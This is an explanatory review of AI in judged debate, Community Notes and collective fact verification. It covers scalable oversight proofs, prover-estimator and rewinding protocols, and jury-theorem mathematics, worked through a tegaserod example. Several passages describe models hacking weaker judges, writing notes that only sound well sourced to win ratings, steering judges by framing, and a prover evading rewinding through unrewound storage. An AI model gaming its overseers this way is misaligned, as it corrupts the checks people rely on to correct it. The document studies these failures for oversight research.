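# AI in debate, peer checking and collective fact verification: designs, risks and evidence

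## Three ways of checking claims, and the parts an AI can play

In collective fact verification, groups of people settle factual claims by checking one another's work. Volunteers on social networks write corrections and rate them, advocates argue opposite sides before a court, scientists review one another's papers, and Wikipedia's editors rewrite the same article for years. AI systems, mostly large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose), have begun to join these groups, for example by writing corrections to posts on the social network X. AI safety researchers are also interested because structured argument between AI systems might allow people to check the work of a system that knows more than they do. In both cases, whether AI brings the group closer to the truth depends on how the group reaches a verdict and which part of the work the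 AI does.

### One claim, three processes

A social media post might read, "They pulled Zelnorm because it caused strokes." Zelnorm is the trade name of tegaserod, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome with constipation. Its maker, Novartis, suspended US sales in March 2007 at the request of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), after a pooled analysis of 29 clinical trials. In its public notice, *Zelnorm (tegaserod maleate)* (2007), the agency reported an excess of serious cardiovascular events, "including angina, heart attacks, and stroke".

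Eleven years later the FDA (2018) set out the counts in a briefing for its outside advisers. In the pooled trials, 11,614 patients took tegaserod and 7,031 took a placebo. A panel at Mount Sinai Medical Center confirmed 13 cases of ischaemia (a blocked blood supply, here to the heart or brain) on the drug and 1 on placebo. A panel at Duke, working from fuller records, confirmed 7 and 1. Most of these were heart cases. Mount Sinai counted 3 events in the brain, the class that includes strokes, on the drug and 1 on placebo. Duke counted 2 and 1, which are nearly equal rates given the group sizes. The agency found even the overall signal hard to interpret, since the trials were short and were not designed to look for heart trouble. So the post is right that the drug left the market over a safety concern that included strokes, but it is much too confident about cause. A reader who looks this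 up may also mistake a later withdrawal for this one, since a later owner stopped selling the drug for what it called business reasons, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Alfasigma Withdraws Zelnorm from Market*.

On X, a volunteer who sees the post can write a Community Note, a short sourced correction. The note might read: "Novartis suspended sales in 2007 after trials showed more heart and circulation problems than placebo. Few were strokes." Other volunteers then rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, the note appears publicly under the post if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful, a requirement known as bridging. A note that meets this requirement is called a Helpful note. The raters don't have to speak to each other. This is an example of *distributed verification*, in which many separate people or systems check a claim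 and a rule combines their verdicts. Meta has introduced similar notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

In *judged debate*, two sides argue for or against an answer before a judge who decides. Here they argue over the same claim, and the judge has not read the FDA's briefing. One debater defends the post by quoting the 2007 notice, which uses the word "stroke". The other gives the counts and adds that one of the two strokes Duke confirmed was a complication of a heart procedure. The defender replies that two is still more than one, and the opponent replies that the drug group was much larger. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge picks a side. Researchers also use the term "multi-agent debate" when several AI models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, with no outside judge. *Agent discussion* is a better name for that, because none of the models has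 to hold a position.

In *collective revision*, a group improves a shared text or answer through successive criticism and edits. Suppose the sentence from the post appears in Wikipedia's article on tegaserod. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit is presumed to have consensus until someone disputes or reverts it. A second editor changes "because it caused strokes" to "because of a possible cardiovascular risk", the first editor objects, and the two argue from sources on the article's talk page. The policy doesn't require unanimity or a vote, and it gives more weight to the quality of an argument than to the number of people who support it. The final wording may differ from what either editor first wrote.

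The three processes also fail differently when people cannot agree. The note stays hidden, so the post stands uncorrected. The debate's judge must still choose, perhaps by guessing. On Wikipedia, the older wording usually stays, whatever its merits.

### Six roles

An AI can be an *author* in any of these processes, writing the note, answer or edit that others check. X lets developers enrol AI note writers, programs that search for eligible posts and submit notes. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of data from September 2025 to March 2026, counted 27 enrolled accounts.

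A *critic* looks for errors in someone else's answer and reports them to whoever decides. A critic of the Zelnorm note might object that "few were strokes" doesn't give a number. A *debater* also attacks answers, but must argue for an assigned side even when the evidence favors the other, whereas a critic can report that nothing is wrong.

The *judge* gives the verdict. In research on AI debate, the judge usually knows less or is less capable than the debaters, because the method is designed for that situation. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 argue before human volunteers and, separately, before weaker models. An *aggregator* combines many verdicts into one, usually with a formula, such as one that counts votes and gives confident voters more weight. A *mediator* searches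 for wording that people who disagree can all accept. Human moderators already do this when they propose compromises on Wikipedia's dispute resolution noticeboard.

Roles from one way of checking claims can be used inside another. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, suggest having one AI attack a proposed note and another defend it, to give the volunteer rating it a structured argument to consider. This would put a small judged debate inside a system of distributed verification. They would leave the rating itself to humans because, they argue, trust in a note comes from the people who evaluate it and hardly at all from whoever drafted it. Their proposal leaves open whether that would still hold if raters came to rely on AI arguments.

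### Checking a system that knows more than the checker

A pharmacologist could settle the Zelnorm dispute by reading the briefing, but checking is harder when nobody available can redo the work. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor check a more capable AI system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define the problem as supervising systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Their example is a language model that has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, but also much that is outdated or debunked. They ask whether a group of people with no medical training could get only sound advice from it without consulting a doctor or a textbook. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that human supervision also breaks down when an AI agent acts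 faster than a person can review what it has done.

This matters because a model often learns from the checker's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Training then adjusts the first model to produce more answers that the second model scores highly.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI model rates the responses, often against a written list of principles. The adjustment works the same way, so the trained model comes to produce whatever the rating model rates highly.

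According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), human labels are expensive, and machine labels can be brittle or exploitable. A rater who cannot tell that a fluent paragraph about tegaserod is false will reward it, and the next version of the model will write more paragraphs like it. Researchers call it *judge hacking* when a model wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Debate is one proposed remedy, since an opponent has a reason to point out the error that the rater missed. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

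### Accuracy, agreement and reach

Published claims about AI fact-checking often switch between three measures of success, and a process can do well on one and badly on another. *Accuracy* is how well the verdict matches the facts. *Agreement* is how much the checkers agree with one another. *Reach* is how many people see the result.

The Zelnorm note could be accurate and still reach nobody if too few people rate it. Most Community Notes never appear in public, according to a Tow Center analysis in Columbia Journalism Review. The same analysis found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes visible each day. That is a striking share, and it implies that people who often disagree approved of those notes, but it does not measure how accurate they were.

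Agreement is easy to mistake for truth because independent people who check a fact carefully tend to converge on it. But people also converge when they share a misconception or when the process pressures them to agree. Carro and colleagues put panels of three AI judges, all copies of one model, through a discussion that had to end in consensus, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels in which two of the three judges had started with a correct background belief. After the discussion, those panels agreed more, but their accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%.

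Approval from a varied crowd is better evidence than agreement among copies of one model, but a varied crowd can also approve a note that is wrong. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI that learns from ratings may learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced, whether or not they are correct. For example, raters on both the left and the right could approve a note that blames strokes for the Zelnorm withdrawal and links to the FDA's notice, because the dispute has no obvious partisan side and few raters would go on to check a table in a briefing document.

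### What counts as a gain

Suppose a judge answers 60% of a set of questions with two possible answers correctly alone, and 70% after reading debates. The 10-point gain could come from the two sides arguing against each other, or just from information that one adviser could have supplied. Experimenters therefore add a comparison condition called *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed. If consultancy also brings the judge to 70%, the opponent added nothing to the judge's accuracy.

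In the standard design the adviser gets the wrong answer to defend half the time. Otherwise a judge could score perfectly by believing everything. This choice shapes the result, as a little arithmetic makes clear. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy when the adviser is right, *b* the accuracy when the adviser is wrong, and *q* the share of cases in which the adviser is right. Then

accuracy under consultancy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

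With *a* = 90%, *b* = 50% and *q* = 50%, the result is 70%, the same as for debate. But if the adviser is right nine times in ten, the same judge scores 86%, well above the 70% from debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the everyday position of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. For that person *q* may be well above a half, so an advantage for debate in the laboratory need not carry over. In training, however, *b* matters a great deal, because every wrong answer that the judge accepts earns a reward.

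The judge's accuracy can also be compared with the AI's accuracy on its own. If the model answers 90% of the questions correctly when asked directly, a judge who reaches 70% with its help would have been more accurate copying its answers.

The human experiment by Carro and colleagues shows how much starting points matter. Judges went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant rise. Under consultancy, other judges went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no clear change. These results favour debate, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from coin-flipping and so had more room to improve. The two groups finished about 9 points apart, a smaller difference than the 16-point rise suggests.

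### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof establishes what follows if the judge and the debaters match the theorem's assumptions. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), early work on debate, which began with a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, assumed an AI able to solve extremely hard computational problems and a human limited to tractable ones. Under such assumptions, one can prove that the side with the correct answer has a winning strategy. No proof can show that real people resemble the judge in the theorem. People may make mistakes when checking, so the guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* include an error rate that must be supplied for each application. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when the checking is correct, a debater can present only true evidence and still steer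 the judge by how it frames that evidence. A debater could do this with a true sentence such as "The FDA's notice names stroke."

Experiments with known answers use a real judge instead of assuming one. Bowman and colleagues used a design called *sandwiching*, which picks tasks where the AI does better than the participants and worse than experts. The participants work with the AI, and the experts only grade the result at the end. In the researchers' own trial, an answer key stood in for the experts. Two groups of five people each answered 100 questions, one group on specialised exam material and the other on a story of about 5,000 words that they had five minutes to consult. With a chatbot's help, they beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The researchers left out one participant from each group who had done far better unaided than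 the rest, because sandwiching only works on people who need the help. The model dates from 2022 and there was no debate, so the figures matter less now than the method. The method only uses questions that somebody can already answer, and the researchers hope that what works on those will also work on questions nobody can answer.

Such experiments mostly use models without further training. In a training run, a model practises against the judge thousands of times, which can expose weaknesses that a single debate would not. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. An experiment with fixed models would have been unlikely to reveal either effect.

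Observation of live systems captures real disputes among people who care about the outcome, which the other methods lack. R Street Institute, for example, could follow seven months of AI-written notes through the same ratings that human notes receive. Public data of this kind record what people wrote, how others rated it and what the platform displayed, but not who was right, and often there is no agreed answer to compare with. In the Zelnorm case, Novartis's own experts confirmed 18 cases among patients on the drug. Two outside panels then reviewed the cases, and Mount Sinai's confirmed 13 and Duke's 7. An analyst who wanted to mark notes about the drug as true or false would have to choose among those counts, and then decide how far any of them supports a causal claim.

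## What proofs about debate show and what they assume

A novice at Go cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two champions finish the game and count the score. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that AI systems argue in a similar way, so that a person could judge how an argument ends without being able to produce it. The paper supported the proposal with a theorem about debaters of unlimited ability. Theorists have since mostly tried to replace the theorem's least realistic assumptions, but each replacement has introduced another assumption.

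### The game and its central claim

Two AI systems, usually named Alice and Bob, receive the same question. Each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. That system wins and the other loses. The debates are used for training, so a user of the finished system can take its first answer without running a debate.

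In one of the paper's examples, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each statement attacks the one before it, so the debate follows a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments and leaves others, such as those about beaches or Hawaii, unexplored. A debater who switches to another line concedes the first, and one exposed flaw is enough to lose. The single line is evidence about the whole tree only if both sides play well, because a strong opponent will choose the line that weakens the other side's case most.

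The proposal assumes that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others. They worry, for example, that a judge who already believes a falsehood will not give it up whatever the other debater says, and a jury may or may not fix this. They also doubt that following one line of evidence always works when the right answer depends on weighing many weak ones.

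The only formal experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a neural network as the judge and pixels instead of language. The judge had to identify a handwritten digit from a few visible pixels. Two programs, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image, named different digits and took turns revealing pixels. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images. This was a hard test, since the honest program had to beat all nine possible lies about an image to get credit for it. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time. The programs also could not lie about a pixel, whereas a debater who uses words can misstate anything the judge cannot look up.

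### What DEBATE = PSPACE says

The theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The theorem is about which yes-or-no questions the debate settles correctly if both sides play perfectly.

In the table below, *H* is the judge's verdict, *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

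| What the judge hears | When the answer is "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) | P |
| One statement from Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice's statement and Bob's reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many alternating statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

A large sudoku belongs to the second row, because a solution is hard to find but easy to check. In the third row, Alice must have a statement that no reply from Bob can refute. PSPACE, in the last row, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is in PSPACE, and so is counting a set too large to list.

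Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must split her count, and says 15 of them are below 50 and 11 are above. Bob knows there are only ten above 50, so he challenges that count. Alice then splits that range, and they continue until she is claiming that a single number is prime, perhaps 91, which the judge can see is 7 × 13. The judge has only added up a few counts and tested one number. Nobody could list all the primes below a 300-digit number, but a debate about how many there are needs only about 1,000 rounds.

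Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because they don't expect any trainable model to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem does show that a weak judge need not be the limiting factor if the debaters are strong enough and the judge makes no mistakes.

### One false step in 1,024

The same halving works for any long calculation in which each step follows from the last. For example, a company ledger might list 1,024 payments with a running balance. Alice reports a closing balance £100 too high because she added one payment wrongly. Bob has done the sums himself and says she is wrong.

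Alice must now give the balance after payment 512. Bob points to the second half if that figure is correct, because the error must come later, and to the first half if it is wrong. Alice then gives the balance at the middle of the half he chose. Each choice halves the stretch in dispute, so ten choices reduce it from 1,024 payments to one. By then Alice has given a correct balance before that payment and a wrong one after it, so the judge does one addition and Bob wins. If Alice's closing balance had been right, the last addition would have matched her figures wherever a dishonest Bob pointed.

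This works only if each step has one correct result. Irving and colleagues note that it breaks down for simulations with random events. In a simulated year of weather, for example, Alice could choose random disturbances that each look plausible but together produce a freak storm, and Bob could not point to any single false step.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob won the ledger debate because he knew at every stage which half was false. If he had good evidence of an error but no idea where it was, he would have to guess at each of the ten stages, and he would reach the false step with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. Otherwise, the last step would be correct and Alice would win with a false conclusion.

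An *obfuscated argument* contains an error that even an honest, capable opponent cannot locate. Beth Barnes described the problem in a 2020 forum post, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) retells her example. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is lying about at least one range, but he would have to factor the number to say which. For a 600-digit number, halving the range about 1,000 times would leave a single candidate. That is short enough for a debate, but Bob has practically no chance of guessing his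 way to a factor.

The judge can't solve this problem by siding with Bob whenever he says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about every sound argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem arose naturally in Barnes's earlier experiments. This doesn't contradict DEBATE = PSPACE, because the Bob in that theorem has unlimited computing power and could factor the number, which a real AI system could not do.

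### Writing everything out

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debater, like the judge, needs only a realistic amount of computation. In their protocol, which no longer uses halving, Alice writes out her complete argument in steps small enough for the judge to check. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks it.

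In the ledger debate, Alice would write down all 1,024 balances. Bob would go through them until he found one that did not follow from the line before, which takes patience but no insight. The trick with the large number would fail because Alice would have to write a line for every possible factor, and no document could hold that many.

The added assumption is that a complete argument exists and is short enough to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a serious sacrifice. In their example of a debate about a large software change, Alice would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the original debate, Bob could focus on one doubtful function and ignore the rest.

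### Putting odds on each claim

*Prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, brings back the zooming-in but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover. Bob is the estimator, and he only has to say how likely her claims are to be true. It goes as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob states the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together would settle it.
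3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides which subclaims count as true for the moment, and therefore whether the main claim would hold. Alice gains if this departs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she predicted, and loses if it departs in the other.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it. In the last round a human judgement takes the place of Bob's estimate.

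Suppose Alice's claim is true only if four subclaims are all true, and exactly one of them is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero, says that exactly one subclaim is false, and gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. These figures are consistent, so Alice has nothing to gain from comparing them. If she pursues one subclaim, it will probably be true, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 25 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way one level down, the error shrinks to about 6 points. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so obfuscation earns her very little.

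Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect a positive payoff whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, Bob can keep her average payoff low without using much more computation than she does, even if she has hidden the flaw in her argument so well that neither of them can find it.

For an argument to be suitable, Alice must be able to answer correctly every subclaim that might come up. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims produce only small doubts about the conclusion. If the probability that each subclaim is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. Overturning it would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies,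 so ρ is 4.

Some correct arguments are not stable enough, and Bob can defeat them by giving low probabilities to many subclaims. The researchers accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish an unstable correct argument from an obfuscated false one, and they prefer it to reject both. They also think people should distrust any conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements. That distrust is reasonable for a review of drug trials, but much less so for a long proof or a computer program, where a single wrong line can matter a lot.

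The formula shows how much work a fragile argument can require. In the ledger, each stretch is correct only if both of its halves are, so ρ is 2. The formula guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. With ten levels, that is 1/2,048. Bob's estimates must be finer than this for the payoff to be meaningful, and the upper bound on his work grows with the square of the precision. The precision requirement alone multiplies that bound by about four million, for a calculation of only 1,024 steps. A trained model might need less work than the upper bound, but the theorem guarantees a saving only for arguments much more stable than the ledger.

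An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and corrected the error.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) examines how much of the judge's time debate requires. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict.

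The proof represents the disputed calculation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂(*s*) bits if the circuit has *s* gates, and then looks up three more bits: Alice's values for the gate's output and its two inputs. The judge therefore reads log₂(*s*) + 3 bits in total, or 23 bits for a circuit with 2²⁰ (about a million) gates.

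The judge's procedure in a longer debate is also a calculation, so the debaters can argue about it in the same way. *Debate is efficient with your time* uses this trick to show that, for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. It also shows that no method can use fewer than log₂(*n*) bits if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input. For an input of a million bits, that minimum is about 20. The paper gives this as the number of queries however complex the problem is, but if the judge's procedure needed a circuit with *n*² gates, the method would use about 43 bits, which is still very few.

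For a circuit, reading 23 bits might take the judge only a few seconds. But this count assumes that the judge already knows what gate number 614,203 does and where its inputs come from. It also leaves out the debaters' work. Alice has to write down a million values, and the proofs place no limit on what the debaters can compute.

A single bit can take a human judge a great deal of work, since it might be the answer to "Did this patient have a heart attack?" Questions of this kind divided the two Zelnorm panels, which confirmed 13 and 7 cases on the drug. The count would treat each of those decisions as equal to combining two bits in a circuit. It also assumes that the judge gets every bit right. When a verdict depends on so few bits, one misjudgement can reverse it. The researchers leave open how judgements of human value would change the count, and whether it would stay this low if the debaters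 had limited computing power.

### Treating judgement as a black box

Theorists represent a physician's opinion, a laboratory test or a web search as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question of a certain kind. A proof *relativizes* if it stays valid whichever oracle the calculation consults. Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute argued in 2025 that proofs about debate must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because the tasks that most need oversight depend on judgements that nobody can write down as a formula.

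The theorem DEBATE = PSPACE relativizes, meaning that it still holds when the calculation can consult an outside source, such as a physician. If the dispute comes down to whether she would call one patient fit for work, the judge can ask her. An older theorem, IP = PSPACE, needs no opponent, because it shows that one powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But its proof turns each step of the calculation into algebra and tests the resulting equations at random points. The method fails when the calculation consults the physician, because there is no equation for what she would say. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), this limitation led researchers to add a second prover who argues against the first.

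The oracle is still an idealisation, because it always gives the same answer to the same question, while the two Zelnorm panels gave different answers. A claim that at least ten patients on the drug had confirmed events would be true with one panel as the oracle and false with the other, and no debate protocol could determine which panel to use.

### Doing without an honest opponent

All the debate results above show that an honest debater can win. They help the judge only if one of the debaters is honest, and Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone can count on this. The two models would also need the right incentives and equal abilities. Irving and colleagues hoped that competition would make debaters honest, since each side gains by exposing the other. The theorems do not show whether training produces such debaters.

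Without an opponent, a verifier cannot check some problems efficiently. Suppose an AI system writes a contract with 10,000 passages and says they are all acceptable, but one is not. An honest opponent would point to it. A lone verifier who reads 100 passages at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and the AI will not help. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no efficient method with a single prover can work for every calculation that consults an oracle.

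In July 2026 Chen and colleagues showed that such a method can work if the calculation is *robust*, meaning its output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In one version of their protocol, the prover first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the questions and answers in the calculation, which stops it from changing them later. It then proves that those answers lead to its conclusion. The verifier then picks some entries at random and asks the oracle the same questions. The prover can support a false conclusion only by falsifying more than a fraction ε of the answers, so a number of checks proportional to 1/ε will probably expose it.

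The contract is not robust, because one bad passage changes the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with random human error, but a dishonest prover can choose where to put its false answers. If five people judged every passage, there would be 50,000 answers, and the prover would need to change only three of them to make the bad passage look acceptable. Robustness therefore has to come from the question itself. A question about whether most of the passages are acceptable can be robust, unlike the one here, which asks whether all of them are.

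### Rewinding the prover

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues keep the robustness requirement but remove the cryptography. They use the fact that whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later.

Their protocol has the prover work out a long written proof, of which the verifier reads only a few symbols. The verifier saves the prover's state when the proof is complete, then asks for one symbol at a time and restores that state after each answer. The prover cannot remember the earlier questions, so its answers have to match a single fixed proof. Without the resets, a dishonest prover could adapt each answer to the earlier questions and never commit to any one proof.

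The researchers emphasise that this fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier does not rewind. For example, a model that could write to an outside file might leave notes about the earlier questions and read them after being restored. Saving and restoring a large model also takes time, which their analysis does not count.

A test of the protocol used the digit-recognition task from 2018, with the same kind of judge as the oracle. In each calculation, the judge saw many random views of an image, each with six pixels visible, and the result was whether it named a particular digit for most of them. The number of views ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, and the figure stayed between 74 and 80 for every number of views tested.

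The number of checks hardly changes because it depends on the calculation's robustness, not its length. The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32, so each random check had about a 31% chance of catching a prover that had falsified just enough answers to change the result. The probability that *t* checks all miss is (1 − ε)^*t*. The researchers wanted this to be at most 2⁻⁴¹, about one in two trillion, which takes roughly 76 checks.

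The test shows that the protocol runs, but the task was easy. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images on which the judge's majority was already fairly secure and picked the views at random, whereas the debaters in 2018 chose pixels to mislead. They also acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by checking about the same number of random views. The protocol is needed only when the calculation does something more complicated with the oracle's answers, which the experiment did not test.

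Only the verifier saves queries, also. In the largest test, the prover still consulted the oracle 67 million times and took about 60 times as long as the plain calculation. That is acceptable when the oracle is a small neural network. If the oracle were a person, the prover would have to predict most of her answers instead, and every wrong prediction would use up some of the error that the calculation can tolerate.

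A third option requires neither an honest opponent nor robustness. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) have the oracle digitally sign each answer, so that a verifier can confirm that an answer is genuine without asking again. They developed the method to protect confidential data such as medical records, after proving that oversight with an ordinary oracle cannot always keep such data secret, even in a debate. With signatures, the verifier has to trust whoever holds the signing key. If that is a physician, the method saves the verifier time, but the physician must still answer every question that arises in the calculation and sign each answer.

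## The mathematics of pooling many checkers

A physician can be wrong, and an obvious remedy is to ask several and follow the majority. How well this works depends more on whether they make the same mistakes than on how many of them answer. Community Notes tries to allow for shared mistakes by giving more weight to approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Some researchers want juries in AI debate for a similar reason.

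### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance that the others are mistaken. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% if *p* is above 50% and falls towards zero if *p* is below 50%.

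For *n* voters, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. Take three checkers who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With 25 such checkers it is right about 98% of the time. But if each checker is right only 40% of the time, three of them reach 35% and 25 of them only 15%.

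Checkers also differ in skill, and a simple majority vote can be less accurate than the best checker alone. Suppose a pharmacologist is right 90% of the time and four laypeople are each right 60% of the time. The majority of the five is right about 79% of the time, so it would be better to ask only the pharmacologist. If the errors are independent, the best rule gives each vote a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's probability of being right. The pharmacologist's weight is then 2.20 and each layperson's is 0.41, so the four laypeople together cannot outvote her. It is hard to know *p* for each person, but a voter's stated confidence can be used instead. Doing so was the most accurate of the group methods that Carro and colleagues tried with human judges.

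### When the checkers copy one another

Independence is the condition most likely to fail. Suppose that on half of the questions, chosen at random, all the checkers repeat one shared answer, perhaps because they read the same web page. The shared answer is also right 70% of the time. On those questions the group is no better than one person, so 25 checkers reach

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 98% = 84%.

No number of checkers can pass 85%, because even a perfect vote on the other half leaves the copied half at 70%.

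A different kind of dependence sets a lower ceiling on the group's accuracy. Suppose nobody copies, but a quarter of the questions are misleading. Each checker is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions and 10% of the time on misleading ones, so individual accuracy again averages 70%. A large group gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%.

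| Number of checkers | Independent | Half the answers copied | A quarter of the questions misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| 7 | 87% | 79% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 84% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 85% | 75% |

A panel of copies of one AI model is likely to have both problems. The copies learned from the same text, so a claim that misleads one will usually mislead the rest, and running the model 25 times mostly just averages out the random variation in its answers. People who use the same model to check claims may also come to share its mistakes. The blog post *Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, which simulates groups whose members share training and habits of thought, raises this possibility for AI-assisted work in general.

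Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Sonnet 4 vote on debates. Panels of three were right 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%, which is no clear difference. The researchers had given each judge a true or false background belief, and in half the panels the majority had the false one. Because the judges mostly voted in line with their assigned beliefs, accuracy was bound to stay near 50% at either panel size. The result shows that voting preserves an error that most of the panel shares, but it doesn't show how often copies of a model share errors that researchers haven't given them.

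### The effective number of checkers

A single figure can summarise the dependence. Let ρ be the correlation between two checkers' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the variance of a panel's pooled error, which measures how far the share of wrong votes swings from one question to the next. If each of *n* judges has an error rate of ε, it is

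ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

Independent judges would have a variance of ε(1 − ε)/*n*. The *effective number of checkers* is the number of independent judges who would give the same variance as the actual panel:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between checkers is ρ, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent checkers. With ρ = 0.1, 25 checkers are equivalent to about 7 independent ones, and the limit is 10. With ρ = 0.5, 25 are equivalent to about 1.9, and the limit is 2. Beyond a certain size, reducing the correlation therefore helps more than adding checkers.

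The effective number of checkers describes variance, not how often the majority is right. In the copying example ρ is 0.5, and in the example with misleading questions it is 0.57, so the effective numbers are nearly the same, but the first panel can reach 85% accuracy and the second only 75%. To predict a panel's accuracy, one also needs to know whether its shared errors are spread across many questions or concentrated on those that mislead almost everyone.

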